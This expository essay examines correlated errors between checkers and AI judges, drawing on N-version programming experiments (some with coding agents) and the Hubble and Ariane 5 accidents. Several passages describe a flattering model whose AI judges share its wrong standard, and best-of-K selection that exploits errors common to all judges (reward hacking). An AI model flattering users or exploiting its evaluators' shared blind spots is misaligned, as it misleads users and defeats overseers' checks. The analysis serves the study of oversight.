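Another way to check without an answer key is to run two checkers and have a person review their disagreements. This exposes errors that only one checker makes, but it misses false agreement, where both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that the rate of false agreement depends on the two checkers' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

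Consider only claims that are in fact false. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects the claim, and let E₂ be the same for the second checker. The error rates p₁ and p₂ are the averages of E₁ and E₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

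FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. The share of false claims that both accept is 0.5% if their errors are independent and about 2.5% if the correlation is 0.3.

False agreement can't exceed 5% here, because the two checkers can't jointly accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts. This is the upper *Fréchet bound* in max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂). The lower bound matters only when the error rates add to more than 100%. If two checkers accept 70% and 60% of false claims, their false agreement is at least 30%.

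Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker in the example wrongly accepts 50. The correlation determines how many of those 50 the other checker catches.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both checkers accept | Better checker's errors that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 25 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0 |

The middle row is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.42 between open models. For two identical copies, p₁ = p₂ = p and ρ = 1, so the formula reduces to FA = p and the second copy catches nothing.

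In the earlier example of a checker that passes 30% of systems with wrong values, a pass from a second, independent checker lowers the chance of wrong values to about 1%. If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second pass lowers it only to about 1.7%.

A less correlated checker isn't always better, because it may be less accurate. Suppose a developer replaces the 5% checker with one that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other checker's. The share of false claims that both checkers accept then rises from about 2.5% to 3.2%.

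The formula is exact for any two yes-or-no checkers that judge the same claims, however their errors arise. But calculating p₁, p₂ and ρ requires knowing which claims are false, so a developer without an answer key can't use the formula to find the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging a fixed list of claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text another wrote.

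### What contradictions can reveal

Some false agreement is visible without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than that.

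In their example, two checkers judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. To anyone reading the verdicts, these 4 pairs look the same as pairs that both checkers judged correctly, because the checkers agree with each other and don't contradict themselves.

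No statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can distinguish a correct agreement from a shared flip. When both checkers accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, the same verdicts are a correct agreement if the accepted claim is true and a shared flip if it is false. Suppose that in 85 of the remaining 90 pairs, both checkers accept only the true claim. There are then 95 pairs in which both accept the same claim, and the verdicts are compatible with any rate of false agreement from 6% to 95%. Narrowing that range requires a further assumption, for example that the checkers' errors are independent, and the developer doesn't know whether that is true.

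The floor is also least useful for the checkers that look best. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, a checker trained to answer these pairs consistently rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are flips and its floor approaches zero, however many errors it makes. Training a model not to contradict itself may therefore remove the evidence of its errors without correcting them.

A shared wrong standard tends to produce flips. The flattering model and a judge with the same standard will both answer yes when asked whether calling the plan brilliant served the user, and no when asked whether it let the user down. Claims about conduct are also harder to pair so that exactly one is true. "The reply was kind" and "The reply was dishonest" can both be true of the same reply, so a checker that accepts both hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

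### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how the correlation assumed so far can arise even between programs written by people who never communicate. They imagine the population of programs that people might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Someone draws two programs independently at random from this population and runs both on an input drawn at random from ordinary use.

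On any particular input, the two programs fail independently, so they both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, a single program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²], where E means the average. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², so:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if all inputs encountered in use are equally likely to cause a failure, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

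Suppose that 10% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. A random program then fails 1% of the time, so two programs would fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. They actually fail together 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of the time, which is ten times as often. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the 10% with θ = 0.1, so the second program's chance of failing on it is 10% instead of 1%.

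Programs can fail independently on each input but not overall. Eckhardt and Lee compare them to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are flipped under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% that independence predicts.

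The difference can be much larger. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, construct an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. Two random programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

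Taking a majority vote among several programs helps if failures are uncommon on every input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Five programs voting together fail about a hundred times less often, but if their failures were independent, they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. On an input where most programs fail, voting makes failure more likely, just as it did for repeated verdicts that were each right only 40% of the time. When a few such inputs are mixed with easier ones, adding programs can reduce failures at first and then increase them. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, failures are lowest with seven programs.

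For AI judges, the corresponding population is the range of models that current training methods might produce. An input with a high θ need not be difficult in the ordinary sense. Telling someone that a plan is weak takes little skill, but many models will fail to do it if the usual training text and raters favour flattery. Once more than half of the models in the population fail, a larger panel drawn from it is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

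Eckhardt and Lee assume that the choice of programs is random, that inputs arrive independently from a stable pattern of use, and that the vote-counting never fails. Their results are also averages over the whole population of programs, so two particular programs may never fail on the same input, or they may share every fault. Littlewood and colleagues add that nobody is likely to be able to estimate θ for a new system, because that would take many independently written programs.

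### Deliberate diversity

Instead of leaving the differences between programs to chance, a developer can require them, for example by giving each team a different programming language or testing method. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this. Methods A and B each have their own failure proportions, θ_A and θ_B, and one program from each will fail together with probability:

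E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance is replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts if both methods have trouble with the same tenth, and five times as common if half of their troublesome inputs coincide. If only a tenth coincide, the rate is exactly what independence predicts, and if none do, the methods never fail together.

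Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes real faults of this last kind, from an experiment with nuclear reactor protection programs. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two functions were never wrong at the same time.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, using two different methods should beat using the same one twice if the methods are equally reliable and either program can raise the alarm alone. The advantage can disappear if one method is much less reliable than the other, or under a two-out-of-three vote, where programs from different methods may do worse than three from a single method. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance between the programs' failures in a real application, so developers have to measure how often their programs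 fail together.

The result is a reason to check the flattering model with a judge that learned what good answers are from something other than users' approval, such as what later happened to the people who took the advice.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Correlation also limits how much a developer gains by adding judges. Suppose there are k judges, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is φ. The variance of the sum of the errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ², from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error, σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

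n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for respondents who resemble their neighbours. Kohli (2026) applies it to panels of language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and finds that nine judges count as only two independent ones. If φ = 0.3, three judges count as 1.9 independent ones, nine as 2.6 and a hundred as 3.3. The effective number can never exceed 1/φ, about 3.3 in this case, however many judges the developer adds.

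The calculation assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. It also covers only how much the average error varies, so it leaves out any error that is the same every time. If every judge scores every answer two points too high, φ doesn't change, and averaging doesn't reduce the error. Calculating φ also requires the right answers, because φ is a correlation between errors. Kohli used the majority label from 100 people as the right answer for each item.

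### Errors common to every judge

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that analyzing judges' scores cannot reveal an error the judges share without outside information or further assumptions. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, that judge's fixed leniency or severity on the question, and an error that varies from answer to answer. Adding some amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error on it leaves the scores unchanged. The amount can differ for each answer, provided the amounts average to zero.

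Suppose every judge gives a flattering answer 9 and a frank one 5. Those scores may be correct. Or the flattering answer may deserve 5 and the frank one 9, so that every judge is 4 points too high on the first and 4 points too low on the second. The judges agree perfectly in both cases, and a hundred more judges with the same error would give the same scores. Disagreement among judges depends only on how they differ, so it can't measure an error they share.

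A shared error does more damage when a system uses the judges' scores to choose between answers. If a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, it tends to keep one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overrating, leaving aside the judges' fixed leniency, is at most √(2v log K), where log is the natural logarithm and v measures how widely the judges' average error varies. The proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by about 73%. Adding judges lowers v only to the extent that their errors differ.

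Finding the shared error requires a measure of quality from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A developer could subtract the anchor's score from each judge's score and treat the differences as the judges' errors. But if the anchor is itself inaccurate, its random errors appear in all the differences and look like an error that the judges share. Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer calculates the differences once with each anchor, and the covariance between the two sets then reflects only the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge that isn't on the panel. Users' ratings would be a poor anchor for detecting flattery, because users tend to overrate the same answers as the judges.

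## Experiments with independently written programs

The only way to find out how much two checkers' errors overlap is to measure it. In the 1980s, software engineers began doing this with programs that different people had written separately for the same task, to test *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis had proposed in 1978. In this method, several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, the finished programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method's "fundamental conjecture," as Avižienis called it, was that teams working separately would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same point in their programs.

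An independently written program should be a better check on a system than a copy of that system. If even independently written programs fail together, agreement between closely related systems deserves even less trust.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known of these experiments in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Each program reads a set of radar points and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It evaluates fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then combines the results according to rules that come with the input. Its output is 241 true-or-false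 values, including the launch decision.

The students tested their own programs, which then had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on a million randomly generated inputs designed to resemble real use. A 28th program was the test oracle, and any difference from its output counted as a failure.

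The programs did well individually. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had kept their individual failure rates and failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51), and rejecting independence at the 99% level required only 2.6. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

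Voting still helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) used the same data to calculate how every possible trio of the 27 programs would have performed. On average, two or more members of a trio failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 698 for a single program, so a majority vote was about 19 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about 640 times as reliable.

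One shared mistake concerned the angle that three points form. When points A, B and C lie on a line, the angle at B is 0 degrees if B is at one end and 180 degrees if B is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. They had misunderstood the geometry in the same way, and the specification didn't cause the mistake.

Other programs failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson recall being puzzled that many of the faults behind coincident failures looked unrelated, and that some were in unrelated parts of the programs. They concluded that the input connected the faults. An awkward arrangement of points could trigger different faulty calculations in two programs and make both fail. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some inputs are harder than others.

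Distance and experience didn't prevent these overlaps. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but faults in their program made it fail on the same inputs as the program of a Virginia student with no such experience.

### Checks inside the program

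Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self-Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, tried another defence on eight of the same programs. They studied self-checks, which are extra code that tests a program's results as it runs. Twenty-four programmers first devised checks from the specification alone. Each then received one of the eight programs, read its code and added more checks. Although the checks ran inside the program, someone who hadn't written it chose them, which gave them a better chance of catching a misunderstanding than a model has when it grades its own answer.

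The eight programs contained 20 known faults, and the checks detected 12 of them. They also detected six faults that a million tests had missed, even with the outputs of all 28 programs available for comparison. The programmers differed greatly in how well they chose checks, and many checks raised false alarms. Only four of the 34 effective checks came from the specification alone, and to write the other 30 the programmers needed to see how the program worked.

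The checks could find faults that voting had missed because they had access to the program's internal state. A vote compares only the final outputs, which can be right even when an earlier step was wrong. Suppose a program has to decide whether two points are less than 100 units apart. The true distance is 80, but the program calculates 60. It correctly answers yes, so a vote would not reveal the fault, but a check on the distance could. With a different pair of points, the same fault might change the answer.

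Voting on the intermediate results requires every program to calculate the same quantities in the same order. Leveson and colleagues point out that there would then be no reason to write several versions.

One programmer wrote a check that repeated the whole calculation with a different algorithm. The original calculation failed 80 times, and the check caught only 13 of those. In the other 67, both calculations gave the same wrong result, so comparing them did not expose the error. A second algorithm protects against mistakes in carrying out the first, but it can still produce the same wrong answer if its author misunderstands the problem in the same way.

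Some other checks missed errors because they computed the expected result with the same faulty code that had produced the result being checked.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson hadn't tested N-version programming properly. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process that "employs diversity requirements, communication protocols, and inter-team isolation rules" to make the teams' work as independent as possible. The critics considered the 1986 experiment a casual classroom exercise by this standard, with a small task and too little testing. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the programs' faults before acceptance.

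Avižienis and Michael Lyu also ran their own experiment, a joint project between the University of California, Los Angeles, and Honeywell. Six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Avižienis and Lyu saw this as a major disagreement with Knight and Leveson's result.

Knight and Leveson replied that independence should be measured by how often programs fail on the same input, not by how many of their faults are identical. The papers on the UCLA project didn't report how often this happened. The project's later tests found only five more faults, two of which were identical. Knight and Leveson also argued that their own programs had more room to differ, because their six-page specification left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, while the UCLA project's 64-page specification prescribed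 many of the algorithms.

They also rejected the charge of poor quality, because their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, which were only an entry requirement for the experiment. More testing might not have found the shared faults, because people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that caused correlated failures.

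Another critic, Mark Joseph, disputed the definition of failure. If two programs in a trio give *different* wrong answers, neither answer has a majority, so the system doesn't output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it gives no result when one is needed, since otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable. Their point holds for a flight computer, which has to keep working. But if the aim is only to detect errors, Joseph's distinction matters, because two different wrong answers would at least raise an alarm. The distinction disappears when the answer is yes or no, as in a verdict on whether a model behaved well, because two wrong verdicts are then always the same.

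The best evidence against the critics came from a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from redundant sensors. The development process was close to the one at UCLA. A group led by David Eckhardt, which included the critic John Kelly, analyzed the programs' failures in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson note that this group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

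Most of the shared faults in such programs may be easy to remove. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also studied 20 programs, found 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% of them were positively correlated, and proper testing could easily have caught most of the shared ones. The two difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification.

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) gave the critics better support. In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same task as the NASA project, from a corrected specification. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 operational tests. The other four each failed between 2 and 2,760 times, and on 57 tests, two of them failed together. Independent failures at the same rates would have coincided about 62 times, so overall the programs shared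 no more failures than chance would produce.

However, only four programs failed, and the individual pairs didn't fail independently. One pair failed together three times as often as chance predicts, while another never did. Both pairs that failed together included the same poorly written program, whose programmers had entered an intermediate result by hand to suit one test case instead of calculating it.

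Cai and colleagues estimate that a majority vote among three of their programs would be 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one program. This seems too high, because their calculation assumes that when two programs fail together, only one trio is affected, although each pair belongs to 32 trios. When all 32 are counted, a trio fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 tests, compared with 139 for a single program. This improvement of about 460 times is still far larger than the 19-fold improvement in Knight and Leveson's data.

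The Hong Kong teams nevertheless repeated some of the mistakes that American students had made 17 years earlier. For example, 11 of the 20 NASA teams and 4 of the 34 Hong Kong teams made mistakes in cutting each sensor reading down to 12 bits, as the programs were required to do. The Hong Kong teams corrected this before the final tests, but its recurrence shows that people can make the same error without any contact with each other.

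Later researchers mostly accepted that diverse programs help but disagreed about how much. In 1997 Les Hatton argued that three ordinary programs could be a better investment than one excellent program, even if their failures were correlated, and that the advantage would grow as the programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time. The benefit of voting first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then later rose as high as 92. The NASA data showed roughly the opposite trend, with a trio only about twice as reliable as one program under the conditions where single programs were most reliable. A measurement of how much voting helps can therefore stop being accurate when the programs improve.

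### Why testing cannot establish independence

Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to produce plenty of data. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider systems that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls. Their example is a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years.

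If independently written programs also fail independently, N-version programming could let testers establish very high reliability from tests of ordinary length. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, a rate testers can confirm, and they run once a second for an hour. With independent failures, a majority vote will fail during that hour with a probability of about one in 100 million. Without independence, the same individual rates are compatible with any probability of system failure from zero to about 1%.

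Testing the programs in pairs takes as long as testing the whole system directly. Whenever two of the three programs fail at the same time, the vote fails too, so the system fails at least as often as any pair does. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show the same for each pair.

Butler and Finelli illustrate the danger of assuming independence with three programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, at least two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate were instead once in ten million hours, more than 300 times higher, testers who ran the programs for a century would still have a 92% chance of seeing no coincident failure. They might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

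Butler and Finelli write that for such highly reliable systems, "negative results are possible, but never positive results." Experiments can refute an assumption about shared failures but can't confirm it. This limit applies to rare and serious misbehaviour, where a developer might want assurance that two auditors wouldn't both miss something that happens once in ten million conversations. It doesn't apply to systems that fail often. If two AI judges each accept several percent of bad answers, a few thousand answers with known labels are enough to measure how far their errors overlap.

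### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical systems because hiring several teams was expensive. AI has made extra versions cheap, and a June 2026 Shape of Code blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming*, describes renewed interest in the method. The post suggests that AI-written code may not need to be as dependable as a compiler's output, as long as the mistakes in different versions aren't correlated.

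Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each model to write the program three times, in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

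| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 698 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a majority vote among three | 37 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed less often on average, but voting improved them by a factor of only three. The 21 programs that failed at all form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of these pairs were of programs written in different languages or by different agent systems.

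The main cause was a mistake about circles. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program should find the smallest circle that contains them. For two of these conditions, many of the agents' programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this error will wrongly calculate that the points don't fit.

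Voting worked well against an error that only one program made. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times, because the other two members could outvote that program. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. About 56% of single programs never failed, compared with 68% of trios.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with twelve models and 224 programming contest problems. Voting among three programs from a single model gave 27% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting among three programs from different models gave 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%.

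When Nogueira and colleagues varied the instructions, asking the models for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or something unconventional, the programs' failures overlapped about as much as before. The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This suggests that a developer can't get an independent second opinion simply by telling the same model to think differently, and that second opinions are least independent on difficult inputs, where they would be most useful.

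Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

When programs from the best pair of models voted, the result was fully correct 97% of the time, while the better of the two models achieved 98% alone. Adding a weaker model's programs to the vote can therefore make a strong system slightly worse. Most of the twelve models were small or already old by 2026, so these percentages may not hold for the strongest current models. The stronger models in the study tended to fail on different inputs from other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

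### Programs with a specification, and values without one

In all these experiments, researchers could tell when a program was wrong because they had a specification and a reference program or known answers to compare it with. They checked whether the programs followed the specification, not whether the specification gave the right conditions for launching an interceptor. If those conditions had been wrong, 27 programs that followed them perfectly would have made the same wrong decision, and a million tests would have recorded no failures.

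The experiments are relevant to values because they show that people working separately can make the same mistake even in geometry, where there is one right answer. But they can't show how much separately trained models' mistakes about good conduct overlap. People disagree more about values than about geometry, so judges with very different backgrounds might share fewer errors about conduct than the students shared about geometry. Models with similar training might share more errors than the students did.

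Ron and colleagues' experiment also includes a small example of an unclear specification. Some of the conditions compare an angle with a threshold, and the specification leaves open which of two mathematically equivalent formulas to use. Because the task treats nearly equal numbers as equal, the formulas can give different answers when an angle is very close to the threshold. The reference program used one formula and some of the agents' programs used the other, and the researchers counted every resulting difference as a failure by the agents' programs. If the reference program had used the other formula, the same outputs would have been correct.

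Questions of conduct produce many more such cases. Two judges might agree that an assistant should be honest and kind, but disagree about how bluntly it should criticize a weak business plan. A developer who scores their verdicts against an answer key has to decide what counts as too blunt before calling either judge wrong.

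## Accidents in which the check shared the fault

Researchers could count shared failures in the programming experiments because they knew which outputs were wrong, but engineers on a real project don't know this when they decide whether to trust a check. Two official investigations, into the mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, describe in detail how engineers made that decision. Both accidents were common-mode failures, in which a single cause made both the product and its safeguard fail.

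### How Hubble's mirror got the wrong shape

NASA launched Hubble in April 1990 and found within two months that it couldn't focus properly. The specification required 70% of a star's light to fall within a tiny circle, but the telescope spread that light over a circle seven times as wide. NASA appointed a board of investigation, which published *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) that November.

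The fault was in Hubble's primary mirror, a 2.4-metre glass disc that the Perkin-Elmer Corporation finished polishing in 1981. Opticians shape such a mirror by testing its surface with light, polishing away whatever is too high, and testing again. Spherical mirrors are easy to test, but Hubble's had to be a hyperboloid, a slightly different curve. Perkin-Elmer therefore built a *null corrector*, a device that reshapes the test light so that a mirror with the right curve looks like a perfect sphere. With such a mirror, the optician sees straight, evenly spaced lines called fringes, and any bend in them indicates an error in the surface.

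This device, the reflective null corrector, contained two small mirrors and a lens. The distances between them had to be correct to within 0.01 millimetres, but the lens was 1.3 millimetres too far from one of the mirrors, 130 times the tolerance.

The records of the assembly had gone missing, so NASA's board had to reconstruct the likely cause. Technicians set the distance by reflecting a beam of light off the polished end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a non-reflective coating and a small hole kept the beam centred on the rod. Some of the coating had broken off beside the hole, and the operator apparently focused the beam on the bare patch instead of on the rod. When investigators tried the procedure in 1990, they found this mistake easy to make, "even probable". The false measurement put the required lens position beyond the reach of the adjusting screws, so the technicians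 inserted spacers to make more room. The board thought that this alone should have led to a thorough inquiry.

Perkin-Elmer polished Hubble's mirror until it matched the null corrector's template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the test light, closer than the contract required. But the template was wrong, and the mirror was off its intended shape by about 0.4 of a wavelength, almost 30 times as much. Physics Today's *Hubble Space Telescope Makers Pay for Costly Mirror Mistake* (1993) reports an error of 0.002 millimetres at the mirror's edge. The company used the same null corrector for the final acceptance test, so the mirror passed. Finer polishing would have brought it closer to the wrong shape, and repeating the test would have given the same result.

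### The warnings that Perkin-Elmer set aside

Two cruder instruments showed the error while the mirror was still at the factory. One of them, the inverse null corrector, simulated the reflection from a perfect mirror, and technicians swung it under the reflective null corrector before and after each series of tests to check the alignment. The fringes should have been straight, but they were curved every time, and no adjustment removed the curve.

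The other instrument was an older type of null corrector made of two lenses. Perkin-Elmer had used it for the early shaping, and used it again in May 1981 to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre, which the reflective device couldn't measure because its own mirrors had holes in the middle. The photograph from this test has clearly curved fringes, but the procedure covered only the innermost part of the mirror, and the engineers didn't analyse the rest.

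NASA's board later found that the two-lens device was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength and the inverse null corrector to 0.14. Neither was accurate enough to certify the mirror to the 0.01 of a wavelength that Perkin-Elmer wanted, but both could easily detect an error of 0.4.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but they never defined the terms, and the board found no record of any certification. Because they believed that only the reflective device was precise enough, they took the curved fringes as evidence of faults in the cruder instruments. The inverse null corrector did have a small error, but it was too small to explain the fringes.

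The engineers explained away each warning separately, but the two together should have counted for much more than one. Suppose they had given the reflective device a 2% chance of being badly misassembled, and each of the cruder devices a 10% chance of a fault large enough to explain its curved fringes. If a misassembled reflective device always produces curved fringes in both tests, one set of curved fringes raises the chance that it is at fault to only about 17%, so blaming the cruder device is reasonable. Two sets raise the chance to about 67%, provided the cruder devices' faults are independent. The chance is even higher if both tests also indicate an error of about the same size, because two unrelated faults would rarely match.

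*Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, Rodney's companion report on quality assurance, includes the opinion of independent optics consultants, who thought the reflective null corrector was the logical choice if Perkin-Elmer were to use only one. But they also concluded that cross-checking the two correctors would have revealed discrepancies "too large to ignore". That may be too optimistic, since people at the company saw some of the discrepancies and ignored them.

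Better cross-checks were available. NASA had required Perkin-Elmer to hire Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror, and Kodak tested it with two null correctors of different designs. The backup matched both, which gave NASA's board strong reason to believe that its shape was right. Nobody used the backup mirror or Kodak's instruments to check Perkin-Elmer's work, because nobody thought a gross error was a realistic risk. A full test of the assembled telescope at the required precision would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, but the board noted in hindsight that a much less demanding test could have found an error this large. Late in the project, an advisory group had recommended simple tests for gross errors, but managers didn't seriously consider them.

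The way the work was organised made a second opinion less likely. The division that made the mirror worked behind a locked door, and the designers of the null correctors didn't follow how their devices were used. The reflective null corrector, which was used to check the mirror's shape, counted as standard test equipment, so it was exempt from the documentation and reviews required for flight hardware such as the mirror.

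Money was also short, so when the polishing was finished, Perkin-Elmer abandoned the final review of the data and reassigned the team. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the company proclaimed the mirror "within microinches of perfection".

NASA's inspector general testified that one Perkin-Elmer engineer was "haunted" by the fringes from the two-lens device, and that the company apparently didn't share the results with NASA, according to FYI: Science Policy News' *Science Committee Hearing on Hubble Space Telescope Repair Mission* (1993). Perkin-Elmer insisted that it had kept NASA fully informed, according to Physics Today. NASA accepted a $25 million settlement from Perkin-Elmer and the company that had bought its optics division, neither of which admitted liability. It remains in dispute how far the warnings failed because of honest misjudgement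 and how far because someone withheld them.

### Two guidance units with the same program

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One guided the rocket while the other ran on standby, and the main computer was supposed to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed.

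The failure took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the standby unit's program tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason, and the main computer had no working unit to switch to.
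3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic message, which the main computer processed as flight data. According to those data, the rocket had swung off course.
4. The main computer turned the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees to the airflow and began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

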